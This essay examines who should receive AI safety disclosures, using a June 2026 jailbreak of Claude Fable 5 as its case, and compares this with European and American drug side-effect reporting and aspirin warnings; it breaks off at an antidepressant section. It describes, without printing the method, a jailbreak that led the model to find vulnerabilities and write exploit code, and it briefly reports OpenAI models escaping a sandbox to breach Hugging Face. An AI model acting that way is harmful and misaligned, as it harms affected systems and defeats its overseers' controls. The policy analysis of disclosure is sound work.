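# Who should be told what about AI safety: the public, regulators, deployers and vetted researchers

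## What AI developers know about risk, and who could be told

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and monitor them afterwards. They learn things that outsiders can seldom find out, for example that a model can help with a cyberattack or that a safeguard has a flaw. Safety disclosure means passing such facts to people outside the company, through a public document, a confidential report to a government, a warning to customers or a briefing for a few outside experts. Some laws now require part of this disclosure, and the rest is voluntary. The dispute is mostly over who should be told which facts, and when, because the details people need to fix a flaw can also be used to exploit it.

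A case from June 2026 shows the difficulty. On June 9 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills and safeguards to keep the public from using them. Within days researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. The next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and then imposed export controls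 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Anthropic's engineers needed the whole technique in enough detail to repeat the result. They used it to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says this classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

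An imaginary hospital running software on Fable 5 would have wanted to know that the service might stop that evening and what the repair would break, but it could have done nothing with the prompts. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8. Loosened safeguards matter to such a customer too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A hospital laboratory would have to know which of its questions were still blocked.

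Before ordering a product pulled, a regulator needs to know whether other models have the same flaw, and that comparison was missing. Anthropic later listed eight other models, most of them older or weaker and some from competitors, that could all produce the same demonstration. For the public, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company was complying with a directive to keep foreign nationals from using its models. Readers had no use for the technique, but they could fairly ask what the danger was and who had judged it. Anthropic could not have told them much that night. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern.

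### Six audiences

An audience here is a group that receives safety information and is defined by what it can do with that information and how far it can keep it confidential.

The public can choose products, vote, sue and protest, but anything the public learns, attackers learn too. Regulators are public bodies that can demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Government test institutes without such powers are better called government evaluators. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested Fable 5's safeguards, although its parent, the Commerce Department, has considerable power. Downstream deployers are companies or public bodies, like the hospital, that build a product on another firm's model or put it to use. They can switch off a feature or add their own checks, but a popular model has so many deployers that a warning to all of them rarely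 stays private.

Vetted researchers are outside experts who get non-public information or access after a check of their identity, competence and security. People can disagree about who should do the checking. According to Masnick (2026), a Techdirt writer who criticizes the government's order, Anthropic asked the cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris to review the Fable 5 jailbreak, and she found it useful for helping defenders find and patch flaws. Masnick quotes an Axios report that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", and takes this to be the real reason for the shutdown. The quoted passage supports only the weaker claim that the episode "added fuel to the fire", but it does show that an expert's review may not settle a dispute if only the company trusts the expert.

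Affected parties are the people and organisations whose systems, data or interests an incident touched. One example is Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached the platform (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). Only an affected party can search its own logs and change its own passwords. Finally, rival developers can test their models for the same flaw, but they are also the people from whom a company most wants to keep its methods.

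### Kinds of safety information

Most discussions start with the results of capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon. The useful result is often how much further a person gets with the model than with other tools. The methods behind the result are a separate kind of information. Without knowing which experts took part and what software they attached to the model, a reader cannot tell whether a reassuring result only reflects a weak test. But a detailed protocol for a biological test may also give someone with bad intentions a list of useful questions.

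Developers also know about flaws in safeguards, like the one Amazon found, and about incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not, through luck or vigilance. Near misses easily go unrecorded. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examined the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports of harm. The database covered tangible harms from systems already in use but left out near misses, vulnerabilities and anticipated risks.

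The risks hardest for outsiders to see come from models that a company uses only internally, because customers don't use these models and outside testers can't buy access to them. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) observed that governments had to rely on what developers volunteered, and proposed a national database where developers would register their most advanced models. But developers would have to register a model only before deploying it publicly, so a model used only by the company's own staff could stay unregistered as long as the company didn't release it.

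### Weighing a disclosure

Whether to tell an audience a fact about risk depends on whether the audience can understand it, has the power or means to act on it, and would hear it in time. It also depends on what would happen if the fact leaked.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had the power to act and heard about the flaw quickly, but it had no common scale for judging how severe the flaw was. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no such scale for jailbreaks, so developers cannot agree which to fix first and governments cannot agree when to step in. Moussouris understood the finding but had no power to order anyone to act. Fable 5 went from release to withdrawal in four days. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, which developers would check and update twice a year, might help a government write better rules, but it could not have helped anyone in those four days.

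The fourth question concerns information hazards, the risks of harm from spreading true information. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that comes close to quantifying them. Assessors score a technique on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it. On the last point, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publication can therefore raise the severity rating of the same flaw. The hazard also fades over time. In Anthropic's illustration, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software vulnerability in December 2021 would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale does not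 count what defenders gain from knowing about a jailbreak, so it covers only one side of the decision whether to publish.

Reporting can also harm the party that reports. A description of a new model or a log of an incident can reveal trade secrets to competitors. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a report can describe the hazardous behaviour and leave out the model's architecture, training methods and data. This works for many incidents, but less well when the training method caused the problem. Liability is harder to deal with. If a company must hand over every test result, and a plaintiff or prosecutor can then use it, the safest legal course is to run fewer tests that probe deeply for problems. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which are legal promises not to punish good-faith reporting, and reports that omit the developer's name. They admit that the style of a test may reveal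 the name.

False alarms also do harm. The June order may have been one. Customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks over a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or a reviewer it chose, though the company also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. Jassy had told the Treasury Secretary that the hacking skills of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies. An official who heard a narrow finding and a broad worry in one phone call could easily have conflated them.

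All of this fits into one comparison, which a developer can make separately for each audience, each version of the fact and each date:

**Net value of telling = expected harm averted by the recipient's action − expected harm from misuse − cost of reporting**

How much harm a disclosure averts depends on whether the recipient understands it, has the power to act on it and receives it in time. The expected harm from misuse is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage the leak would do. Other drawbacks of reporting include staff time, lost trade secrets, needless shutdowns and future tests that a company won't run because it fears having to report the results.

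An example with invented numbers shows how the answer can differ for a single flaw. Suppose a tester outside the company finds a way past a model's safeguards. If the tester tells nobody, attackers will find it eventually and do $10 million of harm. If the tester tells the developer, the developer can fix it in two weeks, which averts $8 million of that harm. There is a 1% chance that the technique leaks from the developer before the fix, which would let attackers do $20 million of extra harm. Deployers get a warning that names the risky function but leaves out the technique, and they avert another $1 million by switching the function off. The warning has a 10% chance of leaking, which would give attackers a hint that lets them do $2 million of extra harm.

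| Who hears what, and when (invented figures, $ million) | Harm averted | Misuse | Cost of reporting | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: full technique, at once | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +7.7 |
| Deployers: warning only, at once | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| Public: full technique, at once | 0.2 | 20.0 | 0.1 | −19.9 |
| Public: full technique, after the fix | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

Publishing an attack technique becomes worthwhile once the flaw is fixed, because attackers can then do little with the technique, while researchers can check the fix and look for the same flaw in other models. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports a flaw privately and then publishes it after a fix or a deadline.

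What is disclosed and what attackers already know can matter as much as who is told, because either can change the signs in the table. If deployers received the full technique instead of a warning, the same 10% chance of a leak would cost $2 million in expectation, and telling them would do more harm than good (−1.3). If attackers were already using the technique, immediate publication would give them nothing new, and its value would rise from −19.9 to slightly above zero. In practice nobody has figures this exact, but the comparison is still useful because it forces anyone who wants to withhold a fact to say which of the three terms justifies withholding it.

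### An early map of facts to audiences

Kolt and colleagues, ten researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, made one of the earlier attempts to work out who should receive which information from AI developers. Their scheme, called responsible reporting, sorts this information into three groups: development and deployment (training runs, data, computing power, current and planned uses), risks and harms (test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities), and mitigations (technical safeguards, security standards, staff screening).

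| Recipient | Information | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | All three groups | Consult specialists, ask the developer for more, run or request further tests, recommend changes to the rules |
| Other participating developers | Risks and harms; mitigations | Test their own models for risks that others have found; update safeguards |
| Independent experts in academia and civil society | Risks and harms; mitigations | Advise both governments and developers |

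Rival developers receive information only if they contribute some. This rule is meant to stop companies from reading others' reports while filing none, and it gives each of them a reason to join. But a careless developer that stays out also misses the warnings, and its customers may be the ones who most need it to have them. The paper does not discuss this drawback at length.

The paper sets requirements for governments too: secure handling of information, technical competence, the legal authority and resources to act, and independence. The first three correspond closely to the questions about leaks, understanding and power. Independence is an addition, and it seems wise after the dispute over Moussouris. The paper leaves open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk.

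The appendices apply the categories to cybersecurity and biology. A developer would tell only the government where its data centres are and which known vulnerabilities its own software contains. It would tell the government, experts and participating rivals about any theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any evidence that a model could help someone make a pandemic pathogen. That is a wide group for the most dangerous results in the scheme, and keeping them secret would depend on how well each member guards them. The paper does allow a developer to send such findings to some government bodies and not others, and suggests that specialist cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be the right recipients. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drawn up its own reporting tiers for biological tests.

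Some information could fit more than one group. A technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, so it could belong with the mitigations that rivals see or with the development details withheld from them. The larger gap is that the list of recipients omits downstream deployers, affected parties and the public. The hospital would learn of a flaw only if a government or a developer chose to pass it on.

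### The case for publicity

A different tradition asks the holder of a fact to justify keeping it secret. Its main argument is that secrecy can hide failures as easily as it can protect safety. The developer usually supplies the estimates in any comparison of harms, and a company with an embarrassing result has a strong incentive to overstate the danger of a leak. Officials have similar incentives. The letter that cut off all of Fable 5's users gave no specifics, and much of what the public knows about the decision comes from journalists, including Nolan and a colleague, who spoke to more than half a dozen people involved. Without that reporting, nobody outside could have asked whether the order was sensible.

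Developers have made part of this case themselves. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the law require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a system card for each model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards at release. The law would also make it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own framework. Once a false statement is an offence, existing whistleblower law can protect an employee who reports one, and every employee can compare the published framework with what they see at work. Anthropic already did most of what it proposed, so the law would have required little change from Anthropic while binding its competitors. That is a reason to examine the details, such as the suggested annual revenue threshold of around $100 million, but not to reject the idea.

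The other argument is that outsiders find problems that insiders miss. Anthropic says that before the launch of Fable 5, company teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found their bypass within days of the launch, though it was narrow and the earlier testers had not claimed that the safeguards were perfect. The researchers had access to the model but no confidential test report, so the episode is better evidence for letting more people test than for publishing everything a developer knows.

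Outside testers can also publish results that are useful to buyers but mostly not to attackers. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models on equal terms to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each one's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it took less than $300 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. A hospital choosing between suppliers would find that ranking very useful. Attackers can also use it to choose which model to try first, which is a real drawback, but customers are now questioning the two developers at the bottom.

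Security researchers have long held that publishing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic endorses this view, but it applies only partly to AI. Thousands of customers can install a software company's published patch, but only the developer can fix a published jailbreak for a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic also notes that jailbreaks are harder to patch than ordinary software flaws. Publication cannot be undone, whereas a company can disclose a secret at any time. These differences favour a delay with a fixed end over permanent secrecy or immediate release.

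The usual compromise for documents such as system cards is to redact passages before wider release. Anthropic would allow this where publication could endanger public safety or the security of the model. But the company chooses what to cut, and readers of the public version cannot tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or just embarrassing, so someone outside the company has to see the full text.

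## Who can see European reports of drug side effects

When someone in Europe falls ill after taking a medicine, drug regulators' staff can read every field of the report, while the public can read about a fifth of the fields. Specialists call the collection and analysis of such reports pharmacovigilance. In the European Union, the reports go into EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs on behalf of the EU's drug regulators. By the end of 2025 it held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EMA decided who may read each field and has published its reasons.

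### From a hospital bed to the risk committee

Suppose an 80-year-old woman in Marseille goes into hospital with a high fever and confusion four days after a vaccination against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease. Her doctor suspects the vaccine but can't be sure. The doctor can still report the case, since EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report even if the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the effect. The woman could also report it herself. A report can go to the national regulator or to the company that holds the medicine's licence, and either way it ends up in EudraVigilance, as EMA's Bahri (2025) explains in *Pharmacovigilance*.

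EU law requires companies and national regulators to report side effects. EMA only encourages patients and doctors to report them, though some countries, including France, require doctors to do so. A company or national regulator has 15 days to send a serious case to EudraVigilance and 90 days to send any other case from Europe. This case is serious because it involved a hospital stay. If the vaccine's maker receives the report, the company files it only once, and the system sends a copy to the French regulator. In December 2025 EMA began automatically notifying everyone who files reports of how well they meet the deadlines.

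The sender picks a term for the reaction from an international medical dictionary, so a computer can count "high temperature" and "fever" as the same thing. EMA looks for duplicates, since the doctor and the patient may both have reported the same reaction.

EudraVigilance took in 1.77 million reports in 2025, nearly two thirds of them from outside Europe. Nobody could read them all in the hope of noticing a pattern, so the first search is statistical. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

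**Reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)**

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the medicine to the reaction, *b* is the number of all other reports on that medicine, and *c* and *d* are the corresponding counts for all other medicines combined. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the database holds 1,000 reports on the vaccine, 20 of which mention confusion, and a million reports on other medicines, 5,000 of which mention it. The ratio is then about 4, which is a reason to look more closely but not an estimate of risk. If a television programme prompted 20 more families to report confusion, the ratio would double to about 8 although no more patients had fallen ill. The method can also miss a real effect, because if many of the comparison medicines cause the same reaction, *c* rises and the ratio shrinks.

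EMA therefore doesn't rely on statistics alone. According to its *Signal management*, the agency keeps a list of conditions that are serious and often caused by medicines, and its staff give reports of these special attention whatever the statistics show. Other leads come from clinical studies and the scientific literature. A lead that deserves investigation is called a safety signal, meaning information on an adverse event that a medicine may have caused.

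In 2025 EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals for the medicines that the agency monitors itself, while national regulators covered the other medicines. Confirmed signals go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which assessed 60 that year. EMA's own review produced 33 of those, roughly 3% of the potential signals its staff had reviewed. The committee can decide that no action is needed for now, ask for more data, have the company run a new study, recommend a change to the information for doctors and patients, or call for urgent restrictions. In serious cases it can recommend a referral, a formal European review of whether a medicine should keep its licence and on what terms. These are formally recommendations, but EMA expects companies to act on them, and regulators can take a product off the market.

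The woman in Marseille is an invented example of a real signal. In 2025 the committee evaluated reports of elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine. EudraVigilance data were central to its assessment, and the European Commission then started a full review, known as a referral. Of the 60 signals, 26 led to new product information, 12 led to no more than routine monitoring, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. Excluding the open signals, about seven in ten led to new product information or a full review.

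### Access, group by group

The current rules date from April 2025. The *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2025) divides a report into 272 fields and lists those that each group may see. The European Economic Area (EEA) in the table is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A spontaneous report is one that a patient, doctor or company sends in outside any organised study.

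| Who | Fields visible, of 272 | Conditions | Reason for the access and its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulators in the EEA, the European Commission, EMA | 272 | Registered, authorised staff | They are responsible for public health, and the law gives them full access |
| Drug companies and trial sponsors, for reports they sent in themselves | 272 | Registered staff | They must monitor their own products and trials |
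| Drug companies, for reports that others sent in | 228, or about 230 with the written case history | For the case history: a formal request tied to a safety question, and a signed confidentiality undertaking | They need enough to find and check signals; the rest could identify people |
| Academic researchers | 228 | An institution in the EEA, a research request, a signed undertaking and a privacy check before publication | The research should benefit public health; European privacy law must cover the data |
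| World Health Organization and regulators outside the EEA | 134 | A standing arrangement for the WHO; a request from a regulator whose country has privacy laws that the EU accepts | They protect patients elsewhere; EU law limits transfers of personal data |
| Health professionals and the public | 53, spontaneous reports only | None | Citizens are entitled to openness; more detail could identify patients or reporters |

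A reader of the public website would learn little about the woman in Marseille. The public gets four fields for the patient's characteristics, compared with 96 for regulators, and sees none of the 13 fields for test results or the case history. EMA also hides the country by replacing the name of the French regulator with "EEA Regulator" and the original case number, which often contains a country code, with a neutral one. If few elderly people in a region have had the vaccine, a neighbour who knew the place, the age and the date might work out who the patient was.

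Nearly every limit in the policy is there to prevent people from being identified. The policy does little to protect commercial secrets, and any company can look up its rivals' products on the public website. A freedom of information request for case data yields nothing more, because EMA releases the same fields either way. The public can also follow what regulators do with the reports, because EMA publishes the risk committee's agendas, minutes and recommendations every month. EMA's *Access to EudraVigilance data* notes that the public data come with guidance on how to interpret them and advice not to change a medication without consulting a health professional. Patients who stop taking a medicine out of fear can come to more harm than the side effect would have caused.

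Under the privacy rule, a university team in Europe may see 87 of the 96 patient fields and all of the test results, while a foreign drug regulator gets 16 patient fields and no test results. This seems backwards, because the regulator could restrict the vaccine for a whole country. The latest revision followed an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor, and it reflects the limits on sending personal data abroad more than the recipients' ability to prevent harm.

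The way EMA treats academics is closer to what AI developers might do with vetted researchers. Applicants describe their question, method and expected benefit to public health in at most 1,500 words. They name one person to safeguard the data, every member of the team signs the undertaking, and nobody may pass the data on. EMA asks for a copy of any article five working days before publication, but only for information, so it cannot veto the findings. It mainly checks whether the researchers will keep the data safe, and does not review whether the research is sound. Vetting on that basis leaves officials little room to exclude a researcher for holding inconvenient views, which was the suspicion in the dispute over Katie Moussouris.

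Access doesn't guarantee that a recipient will find anything. In February 2018 regulators began a pilot in which companies selling certain medicines had to search EudraVigilance for signals and report what they found. By the end of 2025 the companies had sent 61 separate notices. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one. The EU then dropped the requirement to send such notices and ended the pilot. Companies may have had little reason to look hard for faults in their own products. It is just as possible that EMA's staff had usually found the signals first in the same data, or that companies raised their concerns through the periodic safety reports they already file. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that a second search of the same reports adds little if the first is competent.

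### Why a count of reports is not a risk

The public website and its American counterparts let anyone count reports, and it is tempting to compare the counts. A medicine with 400 reports of liver damage looks more dangerous than one with 40. But suppose that two million people took the first medicine and 20,000 took the second. The first then has two reports for every 10,000 users and the second has 20. The raw counts mislead because they leave out the denominator, the number of people who took the drug. Roughly,

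**Reports ≈ people who took the medicine × (rate of harm it causes + rate of the same illness by coincidence) × share of cases that someone reports**

A reader of the database can see the total number of reports, but not how many describe coincidences. Coincidence matters most when a product is given to many old or sick people. If one in 1,000 people of a certain age goes into hospital in any given week, and ten million of them are vaccinated, about 10,000 will go into hospital within a week of vaccination for unrelated reasons. Health professionals may properly report any of these cases, because no doctor can tell from one patient whether the timing was chance.

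People report only a small and unstable share of side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each had looked intensively for side effects in hospitals or general practice, and so could estimate how many never reached the official scheme. The median was 94%. For serious reactions, it fell to 80% in the five general practice studies that compared them with all reactions, but stayed at 95% in five hospital studies. The review is twenty years old, and online forms and direct reports from patients may have improved matters since. Still, only about 6% of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025 came from European patients, and the number of these reports fell by 11% in a year. Underreporting is partly due to health professionals. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care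 Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that tied the problem closely to what they know and think about reporting.

Multiplying every count by 17 would not reliably correct for the missing reports, because the estimates vary too widely. In the middle half of the studies, the missing share ran from 82% to 98%, so the right multiplier could be anything from about 6 to 50, and it probably changes whenever a drug is in the news. Regulators deal with this by checking a signal against other evidence, such as trials, prescription records and studies in which researchers know who took the drug and who did not. Members of the public who look at the website don't have this other evidence.

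### Open data in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long let anyone search its reports of drug side effects, and in August 2025 it began to publish new ones daily instead of quarterly. HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025) quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying that people should not have to wait months for this information. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single website, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace seven databases that together received about six million reports a year and cost $37 million a year to run. The site publishes reports in real time, and the FDA planned to include every kind of product it regulates by the end of May.

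American readers can also see some details that EMA hides from the public, such as the country a report came from. But the FDA attaches the same sort of warning. BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* quotes the FDA's statement that "there is no certainty that a suspected drug caused the event". A report may not have been medically confirmed either. Daily publication shortens the wait but doesn't show how many people took the drug, and it probably leaves staff less time to remove duplicates before readers see a case.

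Academics have used the open data heavily. In *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 10,963 reports on one drug for cancer patients and found 294 statistical signals. The European risk committee assessed 60 signals for all medicines in 2025. The two kinds of signal are not equivalent, because the committee sees only those that remain after several rounds of checking. The 294 have not been through those checks, so a doctor who reads the paper cannot tell which few might matter.

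Some of these results could easily frighten people. *Signal Detection of Adverse Events Associated with Four Dihydropyridine Calcium Channel Blockers* (2026) links amlodipine, a very common blood pressure drug, with reports of suicide and attempted suicide. The paper describes this only as a statistical association. It could also arise because some people overdose on whatever tablets are in the house. Reports of those overdoses would list amlodipine and suicide together even if the drug had no effect on mood.

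In the best-known misreading, opponents of vaccination circulated the number of deaths in the US vaccine database as if Covid vaccines had caused them all. The government required health professionals to report any death after a Covid vaccination, whatever its apparent cause. This rule made the data more complete but also easier to misuse, because the total was bound to be large once tens of millions of old people had been vaccinated.

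Officials can misjudge the data too. In September 2026 a medical journal published an investigative article claiming that US officials knew their method might be missing some harms of the Covid vaccines. Tribe (2026) recounts in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* that other countries identified a rare inflammation of the heart early in 2021, while US officials' monitoring missed the link. If the claim is right, outsiders needed to know the method as well as the reports to catch the mistake.

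Outsiders have arguably been most useful when they checked the system itself. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed up all 603 potential signals that the FDA had drawn from its drug database and published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. FDA staff had already chosen these signals as worth pursuing, so the figure doesn't measure how often raw statistical alarms lead to action.

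They then checked whether other evidence supported the decisions. Among the signals published in 2014 and 2015, they found relevant research on 57 that the FDA had resolved, and at least one study supported the agency's action in only 17 of these cases. Sentinel, a separate FDA programme for studying the safety of products already in use, had published assessments relevant to four of the signals, and none supported the action taken. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that either the FDA acts on evidence it doesn't publish or it needs to evaluate signals more thoroughly. Although anyone can read the reports, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the reasoning behind the decisions isn't public.

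Similar scrutiny has exposed failures by companies. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes research on US medical device reports that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. The researchers said the FDA had let some manufacturers submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information. Legal reporting requirements are much less useful if the regulator doesn't enforce them.

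Companies also worry that open data will be used against them in court. According to *FDA AEMS*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, the new website helps drug companies watch for safety signals but also gives plaintiffs' expert witnesses a new way to use the reports. The same liability problem came up in the discussion of AI reports, but drug companies can't respond by declining to look, because they must file the reports anyway.

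### How far the comparison with AI holds

Doses of a medicine have practically the same composition, so reports from March and October describe the same product. But an AI model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. For example, Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 twice in the summer of 2026, so a complaint from early June might describe something that no user could reproduce by September. A report about an AI model would need to list the exact version, the safeguards in force and any changes the deployer made, and a user would seldom know any of these.

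The denominator is also a problem for AI. Drug regulators can estimate from sales and prescriptions how many people took a medicine. An AI developer can count the requests to its own servers almost exactly, but outsiders can't see the count, and nobody can count the uses of a model that anyone may download. Like the drug websites, the AI Incident Database lacks usage figures, so a model with many entries may simply have many users. Developers could fix much of this by giving regulators their usage figures, which would reveal little to an attacker, though they would be useful to competitors.

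EMA's committee also works within a licensing system. It can recommend anything from a new sentence in a leaflet to a full review, and companies comply because they need their licences. When the Commerce Department wanted to act on Fable 5, it used export controls, which were made for another purpose, and every customer lost the model. Europe's AI law also requires serious incidents to be reported, but a duty to report achieves little unless the recipient can take a milder measure than a shutdown.

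Drug and AI reports differ most in the harm a leak could do. EMA hides fields to protect the patient, and a poisoner would learn almost nothing from the case in Marseille. But the case history in an AI report might contain a working jailbreak, and a leak could harm thousands of people unconnected with the original incident. The 15-day deadline would also be much too slow for such a flaw. Drug regulators need many reports because one case is weak evidence, but an engineer can confirm a jailbreak in minutes by trying it again.

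The European system suits another sort of AI harm much better. For example, a chatbot might make delusions worse in a small fraction of its users, or occasionally give bad advice about medicines. No single case would prove much, a doctor might well be the first to notice, and the pattern would emerge only when someone put many reports together. Regulators could publish the product, version, date and type of harm, and share the conversation only with their own staff and researchers who had signed an undertaking like EMA's. Regulators should expect to miss most cases at first, because doctors still fail to report most of the side effects they see, despite having had standard forms and official schemes for decades, and a chatbot's user may not realise there is anything to report.

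## What two public drug warnings did

Once regulators have confirmed a side effect, they must decide what to tell patients. Two American warnings had different results. In the early 1980s, health officials told parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox, and Reye's syndrome, a deadly disease, almost disappeared. From 2003, the FDA warned that antidepressants could bring on suicidal thoughts in young people. Antidepressant use then fell sharply, even among adults the warning did not cover, and researchers still argue over whether the warning did more harm than good.

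### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome damages the brain and liver, almost always in children and usually after a viral infection. It begins with heavy vomiting and confusion. Among American children reported to have the disease between December 1980 and November 1997, 31% of those with known outcomes died.

The early evidence linking aspirin to Reye's syndrome was only suggestive. *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings* (Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn, 1992) describes three case-control studies from 1980 to 1982, in which children with Reye's were more likely than children without it to have taken aspirin during an earlier infection. But an industry-sponsored report argued that parents might have given more aspirin because the first symptoms of Reye's had already appeared. A federal study settled most of the doubts, but its pilot results came out only around the start of 1985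 and its main results in 1987.

Officials therefore had to decide whether to warn parents before they were sure. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, began to caution doctors and parents in 1980, and the surgeon general issued an advisory in 1982. But the health secretary dropped a plan for warning labels that November, after the American Academy of Pediatrics asked for more conclusive evidence. The next year, half a million leaflets meant for supermarkets stayed in a warehouse, largely because a doctors' committee financed by the aspirin industry had lobbied and threatened to sue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987), the industry had already intervened in January 1982, when three representatives of a company that made children's aspirin visited the academy three hours before its newsletter was to go to press with a warning.

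The news reached parents anyway. Soumerai and colleagues searched four national newspapers and a magazine index, and found almost no articles on aspirin and Reye's syndrome in 1979 and 1980 but more than 30 in 1982. Most of the yearly case numbers below come from *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999). The 1984 figure is an early count from CDC's *Reye Syndrome*.

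| Year | Reported US cases | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 555 | CDC's first cautions |
| 1984 | 190 | Two years after the surgeon general's advisory and the first wave of news |
| 1985–86 | Just under 100 a year on average | Voluntary labels, then compulsory ones from June 1986 |
| 1987–93 | 36 or fewer a year | Compulsory labels |
| 1994–97 | 2 or fewer a year | Compulsory labels |

The warnings may not explain the whole fall in cases. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, also lists overdiagnosis in earlier years, better tests for metabolic disorders and less influenza as possible causes. Influenza probably explains much of the first drop. CDC reported about half as many cases in the winter of 1980–81, when influenza A was circulating, as in influenza B years. Some of the 555 children probably had inherited disorders that resemble Reye's syndrome and that doctors later learned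 to recognise. Doctors also reported cases voluntarily and missed some. *Epidemiology of Reye's syndrome, United States, 1991-1994* (2000) used a sample of hospitals to estimate 284 admissions for those years, while CDC received only 48 reports.

But even the hospital figures show a steep fall. Belay and colleagues cite a rate of 0.06 cases per 100,000 children in 1994, down about 94% from about 1 per 100,000 before the warnings. They consider the 1994 rate an overestimate because some of those patients may not have had the disease. Britain issued its own warning in June 1986, and cases fell there too, including those that most closely resembled true Reye's syndrome, which a mild flu season in America can't explain.

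Parents could also act on the warning easily, because acetaminophen (paracetamol) brought down a fever just as aspirin did, cost about the same and was as easy to find. By 1985, 53% of parents knew not to give aspirin for flu or chickenpox, according to a telephone survey of 1,155 parents that Soumerai and colleagues cite. Aspirin made up only 6% of the medicines that parents in the survey had given for chickenpox. Between 1980 and 1985, doctors prescribed less aspirin to children, but their prescribing for adults did not change significantly, so the message affected the right group.

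The label probably mattered less than the news and the advice of doctors and pharmacists. Much of the fall in cases came before labels were compulsory. *Aspirin use in children* (Hancock, Henry and Sanson-Fisher, 1992) found that 65% of women and 47% of men in a sample of parents in Australia knew of the government's warning, but fewer than one in ten had learned of it from the packet.

### Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts

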